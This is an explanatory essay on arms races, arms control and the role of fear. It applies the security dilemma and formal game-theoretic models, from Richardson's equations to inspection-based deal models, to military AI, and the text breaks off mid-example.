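# Fear, arms races and arms control in the case of military AI

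## Arms races, arms control and the role of fear

An arms race is abnormally fast military growth by two or more states at once, driven by their rivalry. Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or their use. Governments that arm quickly often say they do so because they fear a rival, and the rival often says the same. One reason they don't simply agree to stop may be that fear is not their real motive. But even two states that want only to be safe can fail to reach an agreement, or to trust one. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) into armed forces has made this problem current again.

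### Two definitions

Most armed forces replace and improve their equipment all the time, so the word "race" needs a threshold. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) sets out one that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under Wallace's definition, military spending in two or more states must grow at abnormal rates at the same time. The growth must come from the military competition itself and not from unrelated domestic forces, and the states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in a race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about fourteen years at 5 per cent annual growth and in under four years at 20 per cent.

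The exact number is a convention. Other scholars draw the line elsewhere or give no figure, and Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reports that critics faulted both Wallace's index of arms races and his choice of disputes. For the question of fear, it matters more that Wallace's criterion includes a cause, namely rivalry. A build-up that shipyards and admirals pushed through for their own reasons would not count as an arms race, however fast it went. Rivalry therefore causes arms races by definition, and the open question is what about the rivalry makes states arm. The political scientist Samuel Huntington allowed for two answers in 1958 when he defined arms races as resulting from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears" (quoted in Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016, *Arms Races in International Politics*).

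The standard account of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Their starting point was that potential enemies still share some military interests. They want to avoid a war that neither side wants, lower the costs and risks of the competition, and limit the violence if war comes anyway, according to the passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). These aims don't require a treaty or even fewer weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) explains that their version of arms control included tacit restraint and could mean more of some types of weapon. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), Schelling wrote of thinking about the American military posture and "collaborating with our enemies to improve it".

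Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, as Jervis (1978) recalls in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A government that cannot lose its missiles to a surprise attack has less reason to fire them early in a crisis.

Arms control requires mutual restraint. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, and does not count the disarmament that the United Nations imposed on Iraq in the 1990s as arms control. A one-sided cut can still start a process of arms control if the state making it is trying to prompt a matching cut.

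### The security dilemma

States can frighten each other without meaning to, a problem that Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each worries that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to be safe. This makes the others less safe, so they gather power too, and the process has no natural end because nobody ever feels entirely secure. The political scientist Robert Jervis similarly argued in a 1978 article that much of what a state does to protect itself leaves other states less safe.

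The starting point is anarchy, this literature's term for the absence of a government over governments. Jervis notes that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms nobody except burglars, but states have few measures as harmless as that. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and Germany began to build a powerful one too. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but argues that the British tended to overlook how their own fleet held German colonies and trade hostage in every quarrel, whether or not they intended it.

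Even if Germany had wanted ships only to protect its trade, which the evidence contradicts, Britain could not have relied on that, because German leaders could change their minds or be replaced. Britain also could not have told the purpose from the ships themselves, since a battleship that guards merchant vessels can also cover an invasion. Jervis argues that the dilemma would almost disappear if states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because each could then protect itself in a way that visibly threatened no one. Few weapons other than forts and fixed guns come close to allowing this. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which can be used only once enemy planes arrive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

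So an agreement to stop exposes whichever side keeps it if the other does not, and a state that has fallen behind may not get the chance to catch up. Jervis also gives a case in which officials did not consider such an agreement. A British army memorandum of 1903 on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan covered what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

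### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Scholars disagree about how much of any real rivalry the security dilemma explains. In the spiral model, arms races grow from mutual fear between states that would prefer restraint, whereas in the deterrence model they grow from a real conflict of interest, so restraint may invite pressure. The MIT course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describes the mistakes that lead to war in each model. In the spiral model, a government makes threats to improve the other side's behaviour, but the threats frighten or anger the other side and it behaves worse. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions, and the other side concludes that pressure works and asks for more. When the government finally stands firm, the other side no longer takes its warnings seriously.

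A spiral can worsen when governments fail to imagine that a rival might fear them. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too, and so takes the rival's objections as proof of hostile plans. Jervis found a clear example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt the treaty was against it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them.

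The usual example for the deterrence model is the 1930s. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis contrasts it with 1914. Threats and insecurity may have brought on the First World War, he argues, but British conciliation of Germany helped to bring on the Second. He adds that the history of 1914 is ambiguous and that historians still disagree about it. The Munich agreement of September 1938 gave Hitler much of what he had demanded, and the other powers then sped up their arms programmes, according to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*

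The right model depends on the rival. The handout's main test is whether the other state is an aggressor and knows it. A government that believes its claims are just may take a concession as fair dealing, while one that is deliberately testing its rival will take it as weakness. This is sensible advice, but following it requires knowledge that governments in a security dilemma lack.

Spirals have more than one cause. Van Evera's handout *Three Types of Spirals* lists the security dilemma, psychological bias and flattering national histories. Better understanding might correct a bias, but a government still could not know who will rule its neighbour in ten years. Arming from fear also need not be a mistake. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) argues that a build-up is, in some circumstances, the best way for a state to protect itself.

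### Fear of the rival and fear of war

So far, "fear" has meant the fear that a rival state will overtake, coerce or attack one's own. Governments also fear war itself, including an accidental war that harms both sides. These two fears can favor opposite policies, because weapons seem to relieve fear of a rival but do little to relieve fear of war. The rival may also fear war, which gives the two governments something to agree about.

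Towards the end of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's urgency came from fear of human error, "not of Khrushchev's intention", according to Arthur Schlesinger, whom Jervis quotes. The shooting down of an American spy plane by a local Soviet officer, against Moscow's wishes, persuaded Kennedy to end the confrontation quickly. Twenty years later President Reagan told an adviser that the build-up of nuclear weapons on both sides could only lead to Armageddon, and in 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev told the Soviet Central Committee much the same. Mahnken and colleagues cite recent studies which find that the dangers of the arms race, as well as its costs, convinced both men to stop it.

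Fear of war does not always lead to agreement. If one side fears it much more than the other, the less fearful government can win concessions by threatening a breakdown. The two fears can also reinforce each other. If striking first gives a large advantage, even a peaceful government may attack once it thinks war is likely, because it no longer sees peace as the alternative.

In his 1978 article, Jervis describes the best situation for cooperation as one in which a state would lose little if the other side cheated, but a great deal in the long run if the agreement collapsed. In terms of the two fears, the state has a tolerable fear of its rival and a strong fear of war. Neither condition requires friendship, which is a reason to expect that arms control depends on different conditions from those that start or prevent arms races. Even bitter enemies can show some restraint. Jervis's example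 is the Second World War, in which the belligerents refrained from using poison gas, although miscalculation may have played some part.

### Four explanations of arming

Fear competes with three other explanations of why states arm. A state may arm out of ambition, to change the existing order in its favour. It may arm because armed services, manufacturers and politicians at home gain from military spending. It may also arm because of technical momentum, as research tends to create new weapons that governments feel they cannot ignore. Several of these explanations can apply to the same fleet. The German navy was partly a response to British sea power and partly a challenge to it, while the historian Eckart Kehr argued in the 1920s that business, military and political elites had allied to build it for reasons of their own.

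The explanations are easier to tell apart when circumstances change.

| Explanation | The rival cuts its forces | Intelligence about the rival improves | Budgets are tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Arming slows, once suspicion of a trick has passed | Arming falls if the rival proves weaker or more peaceful than expected, and rises if it proves worse | The government looks for mutual limits that save money without loss of safety |
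| Ambition | Arming continues, and demands may grow | Little changes, since the conflict was never a misunderstanding | Arming slows unwillingly, or the government uses force before its advantage goes |
| Domestic interests | Spending holds up, and its supporters point to another threat | Reassuring reports have little effect on spending | The programmes with the strongest backers survive, whatever the threat |
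| Technical momentum | Research goes on | News of the rival's inventions matters more than news of its intentions | Forces buy fewer weapons but protect research |

Much of the row on fear comes from Jervis's *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001). According to Jervis, states driven by fear would be ready to return genuine concessions, though they would suspect that friendly gestures were meant to make them lower their guard. They would have avoided much of the conflict if each could have read the other's archives. Most of the other entries are inferences from the logic of each explanation. There is a precedent for the suggestion that an ambitious government may strike when resources run short. According to History News Network, Hitler accepted by 1939 that Germany's rivals had more resources and that time was against him, and he chose to risk a general war.

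In practice the rows are hard to tell apart. The same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, so Jervis recommends that scholars consult the archives. He also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which the fear is genuine but nothing the rival can reasonably do will relieve it. If two states each feel safe only with the larger army, a cut by one will not lead the other to make a matching cut, and the fearful state will look just like the ambitious one. One motive can also lie behind another. Khrushchev may have put missiles in Cuba partly to press the Western powers over Berlin, which looks like ambition, but his aims in Berlin included propping up East Germany, which looks like fear.

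In the mathematical model in Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), better monitoring of a sudden build-up lets two states safely stop at a lower level of arms, even when both would like to conquer each other. A fall in arming after intelligence improves is therefore weak evidence that the states wanted only safety. Technical momentum is also hard to separate from fear, because laboratories can justify almost any project by pointing to what a rival might invent. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said in 1967 that even "realistically potential actions" by one nuclear power set off reactions by the other. Mahnken and colleagues point out that a race can begin for one reason and continue for another, so the best explanation of a state's early military budgets may not explain its later ones.

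### What military AI covers

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, in applications ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting, command and autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. These weapons get most of the public attention but are only part of the field. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, general-purpose technologies with uses in every industry, rather than to a missile or a tank.

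Military competition in AI differs from the commercial contest to build the most capable models. Companies compete for customers, engineers and computing power, and one can win without making any state less safe. Scharre notes that most private investment in AI does not go into weapons. The two contests still overlap because AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, and an army may adapt a model that a company built to write software. But company spending on models is not evidence of an arms race in Wallace's sense. Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI did not meet that standard either, and described the competition as a security dilemma instead.

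The description fits military AI in at least two respects. First, a rival can count ships and missiles but cannot easily count AI systems. Second, machines may make decisions faster than people, so a state that automates to protect itself puts pressure on others to do the same. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions over to faster machines, even if the decisions were bad. Fear of a rival may therefore leave commanders on all sides with less control over a war than they would like, which is itself a reason to fear war.

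Scharre adds that haste could lead armed forces to field AI systems before testing them properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers, short of time, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The example illustrates the danger of haste, but it fits poorly in an argument about international competition, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which belongs under domestic interests more than under fear.

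## Formal models of why states arm

In a formal model, the modeller makes a few exact assumptions about what two governments want, know and can do, then works out how much they would arm. Modellers can use this method to answer questions that verbal arguments about the security dilemma leave open, such as whether two governments that both prefer peace would ever race, and how common real aggressors must be before they do.

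### Richardson's equations

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms race model reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death, but Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, credits it with shaping how most later analysts thought about the subject. It consists of two equations:

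dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms levels of two states, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The first term on the right represents each state building faster the more arms its rival has, and the "defence coefficients" k and l measure how strongly each reacts. The second term represents the slowing effect of a state's own arsenal, since arms cost money and tire the public, and a and b measure the strength of this effect. The last term, g or h, is a grievance that does not depend on anyone's arms. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, it is positive when a state is dissatisfied and negative when it is content.

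In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) admitted that his treatment was a caricature, but thought it instructive because large groups behave more regularly than individuals. He named no country in the equations because he supposed that the motives were common to mankind.

Whether arms levels settle depends on how strong the reactions are relative to the brakes. If one state permanently adds a unit of arms, the other eventually adds l/b units in reply, and the first then adds k/a units for each of those. Each round of replies is smaller than the last if ab is greater than kl, so the build-up levels off, but larger than the last if kl is greater.

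If two identical states have a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and k = l = 0.5, each state's spending settles at 20, where a reaction of 10 and a grievance of 10 balance a brake of 20. If k and l are 0.9, it settles at 100, because stronger reactions multiply spending by five even with the same grievance. If they are 1.1, the reaction alone outweighs the brake and spending grows without limit. Starting from zero, it reaches about 170 after ten units of time, 640 after twenty and 1,900 after thirty.

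Even states that are content with each other can race in this model. If k and l stay at 1.1 but both grievances are −10, two states that start with less than 100 units each will disarm, while two that start with more will race. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness of this kind.

Richardson also compared fear with rivalry, by which he meant the wish to keep up. A fearful state reacts to the size of the other's arsenal, while a state that wants to keep up reacts to the gap between the two arsenals, so k(y − x) replaces ky. Arms levels then always settle. In the symmetric example there is no gap, and both states stop at 10 whatever the value of k. Since arms races do occur, Richardson concluded that rivalry could not adequately explain them, though he had no doubt that it played some part.

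This argument for fear is weaker than it looks. Two states that each wanted twice the other's arms could also race without limit, and a state might want that margin to conquer. Before the First World War, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which Smith gives as a historical example of a reaction rule. A state could adopt such a rule out of fear, out of ambition, or because its navy ministry wanted more ships.

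Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the points lay almost on a straight line, as the model required. The slope implied that reactions exceeded the brake by about 0.73 a year, well inside the unstable range. But he had only four points, and he assumed that the two alliances had identical reactions and brakes. Smith adds that arms industries and their political allies inside each country could produce the same exponential growth without any reaction to the rival, a problem that also affects later regressions based on the model.

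The standard objection is that these states only react. As Fearon points out, they do not choose how much to arm or whether to attack. Richardson himself said that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government that did stop to think would see where the race was heading, and might offer a deal or attack early. The coefficients can also be interpreted in more than one way. Although k is called a defence coefficient, the motive behind it may not be defensive. The brake could stand for public fatigue, bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a state approaches a target it has already chosen.

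### Two games with the same outcome

In the simplest game-theoretic models, two governments each decide once, at the same time, whether to arm. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes this choice with three quantities: the cost of new weapons, the loss from going without them while the rival arms, and the gain from having them while the rival does not. If neither side arms, both get a payoff of zero.

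Suppose that arming lowers a state's payoff by 4 and falling behind lowers it by 10. If a lead raises the payoff by 6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives State A's payoff first.

| | B arms | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A arms** | −4, −4 | 2, −10 |
| **A holds back** | −10, 2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by arming if B arms, since −4 is better than −10. A also does better by arming if B holds back, since 2 is better than 0. B faces the same payoffs, so both arm and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither armed. Fear may be present, but the result does not depend on it, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint would arm to gain the lead.

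If a lead is worth only 1 and nothing else changes, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag together, but each may leave to chase a hare if he doubts the others will stay.

| | B arms | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A arms** | −4, −4 | −3, −10 |
| **A holds back** | −10, −3 | 0, 0 |

A state still does best to arm if it expects its rival to arm, but it now does best to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Only fear that the rival will arm prevents mutual restraint. With these numbers, a state should arm if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will.

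When both sides arm, the two games produce the same observable behavior. In both, the states buy the same weapons at the same price, and each would have been worse off without them. The games differ in what each state would have done if it had trusted the other not to arm, which cannot be inferred from military budgets.

Jervis used the stag hunt in his 1978 article and argued that spirals happen partly because governments do not understand them. Baliga and Sjöström find this puzzling as an account of rational governments. If both sides know they are in a stag hunt, and each knows that the other knows, it is unclear why they could not agree to hold back. A model in which rational governments race out of fear therefore needs some reason for each to keep doubting that the other will hold back.

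### How a few aggressors can make peaceful states arm

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government knows its own cost of arming, but knows only the range of its rival's possible costs and how likely each is. The cost covers more than money, since it depends on what else a leader wants to do with the resources. Every government would arm if it were sure that its rival would, but nearly all would prefer that neither side armed. The exceptions are committed aggressors, for which a lead is worth more than the cost of arming, so they arm whatever the rival does.

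In an invented example, the loss from falling behind is again 10, a lead is worth 0.4, and the possible costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Aggressors, whose costs are below 0.4, then make up 5 per cent of possible governments. A government with a cost of 0.8 would prefer to stay unarmed if it were sure its rival would do the same, but a 5 per cent chance of losing 10 is enough to make arming the better choice.

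The same reasoning applies to the 11 per cent of governments with costs of up to 0.88. A government that follows this reasoning must expect a rival to arm with a probability of at least 11 per cent, so governments with costs of up to about 1.5, or 18 per cent of the total, will arm too. Further steps raise the share to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Governments can work through all these steps before any of them builds a weapon. Both states arm in every pair, even though in nine out of ten pairs neither is an aggressor.

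If costs are evenly spread, any share of aggressors above zero, even one below 5 per cent, has the same effect after enough steps. The exact requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with costs no higher than c and d is the loss from falling behind. This means that whatever a government's cost of arming, enough governments have the same cost or a lower one to frighten it into arming too.

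The condition fails when few governments have low costs of arming. Suppose that the share with costs below c is (c/8)² instead of c/8. Even if the value of a lead rises to about 1.8, so that aggressors remain at 5 per cent, the spread of arming can stop once about 12 per cent of governments arm. Universal arming is still possible, since every government would arm if it were sure that its rival would, but it is no longer the only outcome.

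The spread also depends on uncertainty about both states' motives. If everyone knows that one state finds arming very costly, its rival has little reason to fear it, and the spread stops. It also stops if each government can estimate the other's cost fairly precisely. Better knowledge of even one side's motives could therefore prevent a race.

An "aggressor" here need not intend to attack. Baliga and Sjöström note that their mathematics stays the same if the private information concerns a benefit from arming instead of a cost. Their examples include the prestige of leading a nuclear state and the support of a constituency that wants new weapons. A government that arms to please its shipyards would therefore start the same chain as one that plans a conquest, so domestic interests could account for the first few per cent and fear for the rest.

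### When talk can stop the spread

No court can enforce a treaty in this model, so a treaty is only talk, and there is reason to think talk would fail. Every government, peaceful or not, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. If they all send the same message, nobody learns anything from it. Baliga and Sjöström also prove that talk cannot prevent a race if governments simply split into two groups, with those more inclined to arm talking tough and the rest talking peace.

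Communication can work if governments send messages according to their costs of arming. Those with the highest costs, usually the great majority, sincerely send a peaceful message. Those with the lowest costs, including all the aggressors, send the same message insincerely, and those in between send an aggressive one. If both messages are aggressive, neither side arms. If one is aggressive and the other peaceful, both arm. If both are peaceful, the insincere governments arm and the sincere ones do not.

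Two aggressive messages lead to restraint because only the governments between the aggressors and the sincerely peaceful majority send them, and these governments are willing to hold back if the rival will. They most want to know what the rival is about to do. An aggressive message gives them that certainty, though it also leads to more races. Aggressors would rather pose as peaceful and arm against a rival that believes them. The sincere majority accept this danger because they will rarely meet an insincere partner, and they would get into more races if they sent an aggressive message. No government therefore gains by changing its message, given what the others are doing.

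If aggressors are rare enough, this kind of talk cuts the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. But they may have to be very rare. With the even spread of costs used above, both states stay unarmed in only about 44 per cent of pairings when aggressors make up 5 per cent of governments, and in about 86 per cent when only one government in a thousand is an aggressor. Any talk that prevents races will also sometimes leave a peaceful government unarmed against an aggressor.

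Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as an example of an insincere peaceful talker. In 1935 he accepted a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British fleet, without intending to keep it. They place Ronald Reagan among the tough talkers who could still make a deal, since he denounced the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control talks with it. These cases help illustrate the types, but they are a weak test of the model because anyone can assign a leader to a type once the outcome is known.

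The same reasoning can lead to war as well as to arming. In *Causes of War*, a later survey, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) apply it to the decision to attack when striking first brings an advantage, and call the result a Hobbesian trap. Thomas Hobbes had argued that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, people would have to suspect everyone because they could not tell the two apart. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish this fear of an immediate attack from the fear that a rival will grow too strong later. The second fear can cause a war even when neither side is uncertain about the other's aims, because a rising state cannot bind itself to future moderation.

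### The hawk's view

Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot settle the dispute between the spiral model and deterrence theory, because they assume that mutual distrust causes the trouble. Kydd (2000), in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, assumes the opposite. In Kydd's model, two states want the same thing and each knows it, but they race because at least one is unsure how much military spending the other can bear.

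In the model described in *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (Arlt 2018), two states dispute something divisible, such as territory. State 1 proposes a division, which State 2 accepts or rejects. Each state then decides how much of its national income to spend on arms, State 1 makes another proposal, and finally either state may attack. Spending on arms improves a state's chance of winning a war but leaves less for consumption. Both states suffer losses in a war, so there is always some division that both prefer to fighting.

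A simplified example, which leaves out attitudes to risk, shows why arms matter even if nobody uses them. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 to each side and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If State 1 has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 0.5 from a war and will accept nothing less. State 2 can expect 0.3, so it will let State 1 have up to 0.7. If State 1 then arms until its chance of winning is 80 per cent, the range that both would accept moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. If State 1 held 0.55 of the territory at the start, it can now credibly threaten war and will gain territory without fighting.

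When each side knows the other's income, both can foresee the division such a contest would produce. They agree on it at once and arm only enough to preserve it. The race begins when State 2 does not know whether State 1 is rich or poor. A poor state wants to appear rich, so a sceptical State 2 rejects State 1's demand. If State 1 is rich, it then arms heavily enough to force a change. If it is poor, it arms only to protect what it has. Either way, State 2 learns State 1's income from its spending, and the two sides settle. A more trusting State 2 would have accepted the demand and avoided the race, at the risk of giving in to a bluff.

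In this model, State 2 justifiably fears coercion. Reassurance about State 1's intentions would be useless, since State 2 already understands them. Kydd concludes that arms control is hardest to achieve when states most need it, during a dispute in which at least one side is unsure of the other's strength. On this account, arms races need not make war more likely and may make it less likely, because they reduce uncertainty.

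The second conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. War never occurs in Kydd's model because the race reveals the only unknown fact before either state has to decide whether to attack, and because the states can divide the prize however they like. Arlt contrasts this with a 2005 model by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, in which the territory cannot be divided, one side does not know how much the other values it, and arming can end in peace or war. In another model, published in 1997, Kydd has the states doubt each other's aims. Two states that want only security but suspect each other of greed both arm, and each takes the other's weapons as confirmation and attacks. An arms race may therefore calm a dispute when it reveals how much a rival can afford, but may start a war when states take it as evidence of a rival's aims.

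### Arming when nothing is hidden

Both kinds of model depend on one state's uncertainty about another. Fearon shows that states may arm heavily even without such uncertainty. Unlike earlier models, his also combines repeated decisions about building weapons, arsenals that accumulate and the option to attack at any time.

In the simplest version of the model, two identical states begin with no arms. In each period, both states may build one unit of arms and then, after seeing what the other has built, may attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If conquest is attractive enough to repay the cost of arms, and both states care enough about the future, they will build until neither could win by a breakout, a sudden or secret build-up meant to gain a lead before the other side can respond.

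If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to win, each state builds one unit and stops, since a second would give it only a two-to-one advantage. If an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's arms, each state builds three. At two units each, one more would give a state a three-to-two advantage, enough to win, but at three each, one more would give it only four to three. At a required ratio of 1.1, each builds eleven. As the ratio approaches one, the race continues without limit. The states know each other's aims in every case, and the cases differ only in how much a small lead would help an attacker.

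In this model, states arm out of both ambition and fear, and each motive depends on the other. Each state arms because its rival would attack if it could. This fear is justified, so friendly messages would not relieve it. If conquest were worth little compared with the cost of weapons, neither state would build any. Even without a treaty, both states stop arming at a definite level, once gaining a lead is no longer worthwhile.

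Fearon also considers a greedy state facing one that wants only security. When a race between them ends peacefully, the security-seeker has at least as many arms as its rival, and often more. It needs them to deter an attack, whereas the greedy state faces no attack and gains nothing from an army it cannot use. Anyone judging motives by the size of arsenals could therefore mistake the security-seeker for the greedy state. Fearon notes, however, that a greedy government may have domestic reasons for a large army, which his model leaves out.

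*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) presents a later model in which arms are useful in ordinary disputes too. States can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only up to the point where one of them would prefer war. Arming to deter an attack makes peace more expensive. A state that spends more to keep the peace has less to lose from war, so its rival has to arm more to deter it, and both sides end up spending more. As in Fearon's earlier model, this can happen without any state misjudging another's intentions.

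*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues, against most of this literature, that a growing advantage for the attacker does not always make all states worse off. In its model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because deterrence is then cheap. As the attacker's advantage grows, their welfare falls at first, but beyond some point it rises again. If that is right, whether a new weapon that favours attack leaves states worse off depends on how far attack was favoured already.

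### Telling the models apart

Every model can produce two heavily armed states, so the useful evidence for telling them apart is what makes states change course. If Baliga and Sjöström's model fits a particular race, good evidence that the rival is peaceful should slow it, even if the rival's economy is booming. In Kydd's model, states respond to the booming economy, and evidence about the rival's aims changes little because nobody doubted them. In Fearon's model, states would respond mainly to better satellites or stronger defences, since either would make a breakout less rewarding.

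Talk should also have different effects in each model. It does nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where both sides will arm regardless. In a stag hunt with private costs, exchanging messages can change how much states build. In Kydd's model, states should settle only after their spending has shown which of them can keep building, and the terms should favour that state.

Another clue is how a state responds when its rival gets tougher. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that toughness provokes a tough response when conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it tends to make the other side back down. A state that cuts its forces as its rival builds up does not fit Richardson's basic equations, unless its grievance has turned into goodwill or its costs have become unbearable. A fuller version, which Richardson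 published in 1939 and repeated in his 1951 article, includes a term for submissiveness, since states arm partly to intimidate their enemies.

These differences affect which policies can slow an arms race. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to slow arms races that arise from different preferences and kinds of uncertainty. A one-sided cut might reassure a frightened rival in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only gives the rival a lead. Inspection is also hard to negotiate, because a state may not want to reveal what it has.

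A model cannot show which game two actual governments are playing. That depends on how much each would value a lead, how much it would suffer from falling behind and what it believes about the other. Outsiders cannot observe these things directly, and governments have reasons to misreport them. Even complete data on arming would not always help. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear can spread until every government arms, and the record would then look the same whether aggressors made up 1 per cent of them or 90. Smith observes that game theorists have mostly used historical examples to motivate their mathematics rather than to test it.

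Most of the models also treat a state as a single actor with consistent preferences. They use one number to represent a cabinet's fear of a neighbouring state, an admiral's desire for battleships and a shipyard owner's desire for orders.

Which model fits an arms race depends on the historical facts, as the years before 1914 show. In 2004 Baliga and Sjöström cited the Anglo-German race as a case that scholars often attribute to mutual distrust. In their survey twenty years later, they add that the historian Fritz Fischer thought Germany sought territorial and commercial expansion in both world wars, and they take the dispute that followed as a sign of how hard it is to discern true motives. If Fischer was right, Britain's situation was closer to Kydd's model than to theirs. Both models are mathematically sound, so only evidence about what German leaders wanted could show which one fits.

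## Formal models of why agreement is hard

Governments often reject arms control because they fear that the other side would cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this fear alone cannot explain why agreements are so uncommon. A state's resolve is hard to observe, but inspectors can observe its weapons programme if the state gives them enough access. With good enough inspection, the other side would detect cheating at once and respond, so neither side would need to trust the other, and it would not matter whether one of them was an aggressor.

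Inspection should therefore let states escape the security dilemma and save a lot of money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. Coe and Vaynman use a model to try to explain why states so rarely use inspection in this way.

### A game with monitoring

The model has two states in a dispute over something they can divide. One of them might arm, and the other might monitor it. (The results are similar when both can arm.) Each period of the game runs as follows:

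1. The monitoring state either takes a costly action, which ends the game, or offers a division of whatever is in dispute.
2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to inspection.
3. It accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection ends the game in conflict.
4. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. An investment costs k and produces new weapons with probability λ.
5. If the investment fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt before it makes its next offer.

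The costly action can be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or a matching build-up. The model does not distinguish between these ways of preserving power, so "conflict" here covers both war and an arms race.

The monitoring state detects a failed investment with probability τ. Without inspection, it relies on unilateral monitoring (satellites, spies and interception), and τ is low. Inspection raises τ. The monitoring state can miss a failed investment, but it never gets a false alarm. If an investment succeeds, both sides know at once, and the newly armed state can demand a larger share.

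Suppose first that the two states make no deal. The arming state then invests whenever it can, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or fights. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman point out that the arming state also keeps inspectors out, because they would learn things useful to its rival in a conflict. It does this even though it has no arming to hide, since both sides know that it is investing. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of a hidden weapon, as the United States discovered in Iraq after 2003.

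In a deal, the arming state does not invest, and the monitoring state offers it a larger share in return. If the monitoring state detects an investment, it stops making these offers and both states go back to what they would have done without a deal.

### Deals without inspection

A deal that relies on unilateral monitoring can work if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The table gives the meaning of each term, with invented values for an example.

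| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff next period counts compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces new weapons | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance of detecting an investment that fails | 0.2 or 0.4 |
| S | What the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict | 2 |
| k | Cost of one period's investment | 0.1 |
| W | What the arming state could get once newly armed | 11 |
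| V | What it would get if the deal collapsed before it had new weapons | 3 |

The right side of the condition is the temptation to cheat. New weapons would improve the arming state's position by W − V, which is 8 here, but the investment works only one time in ten and costs 0.1. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8, or 0.66.

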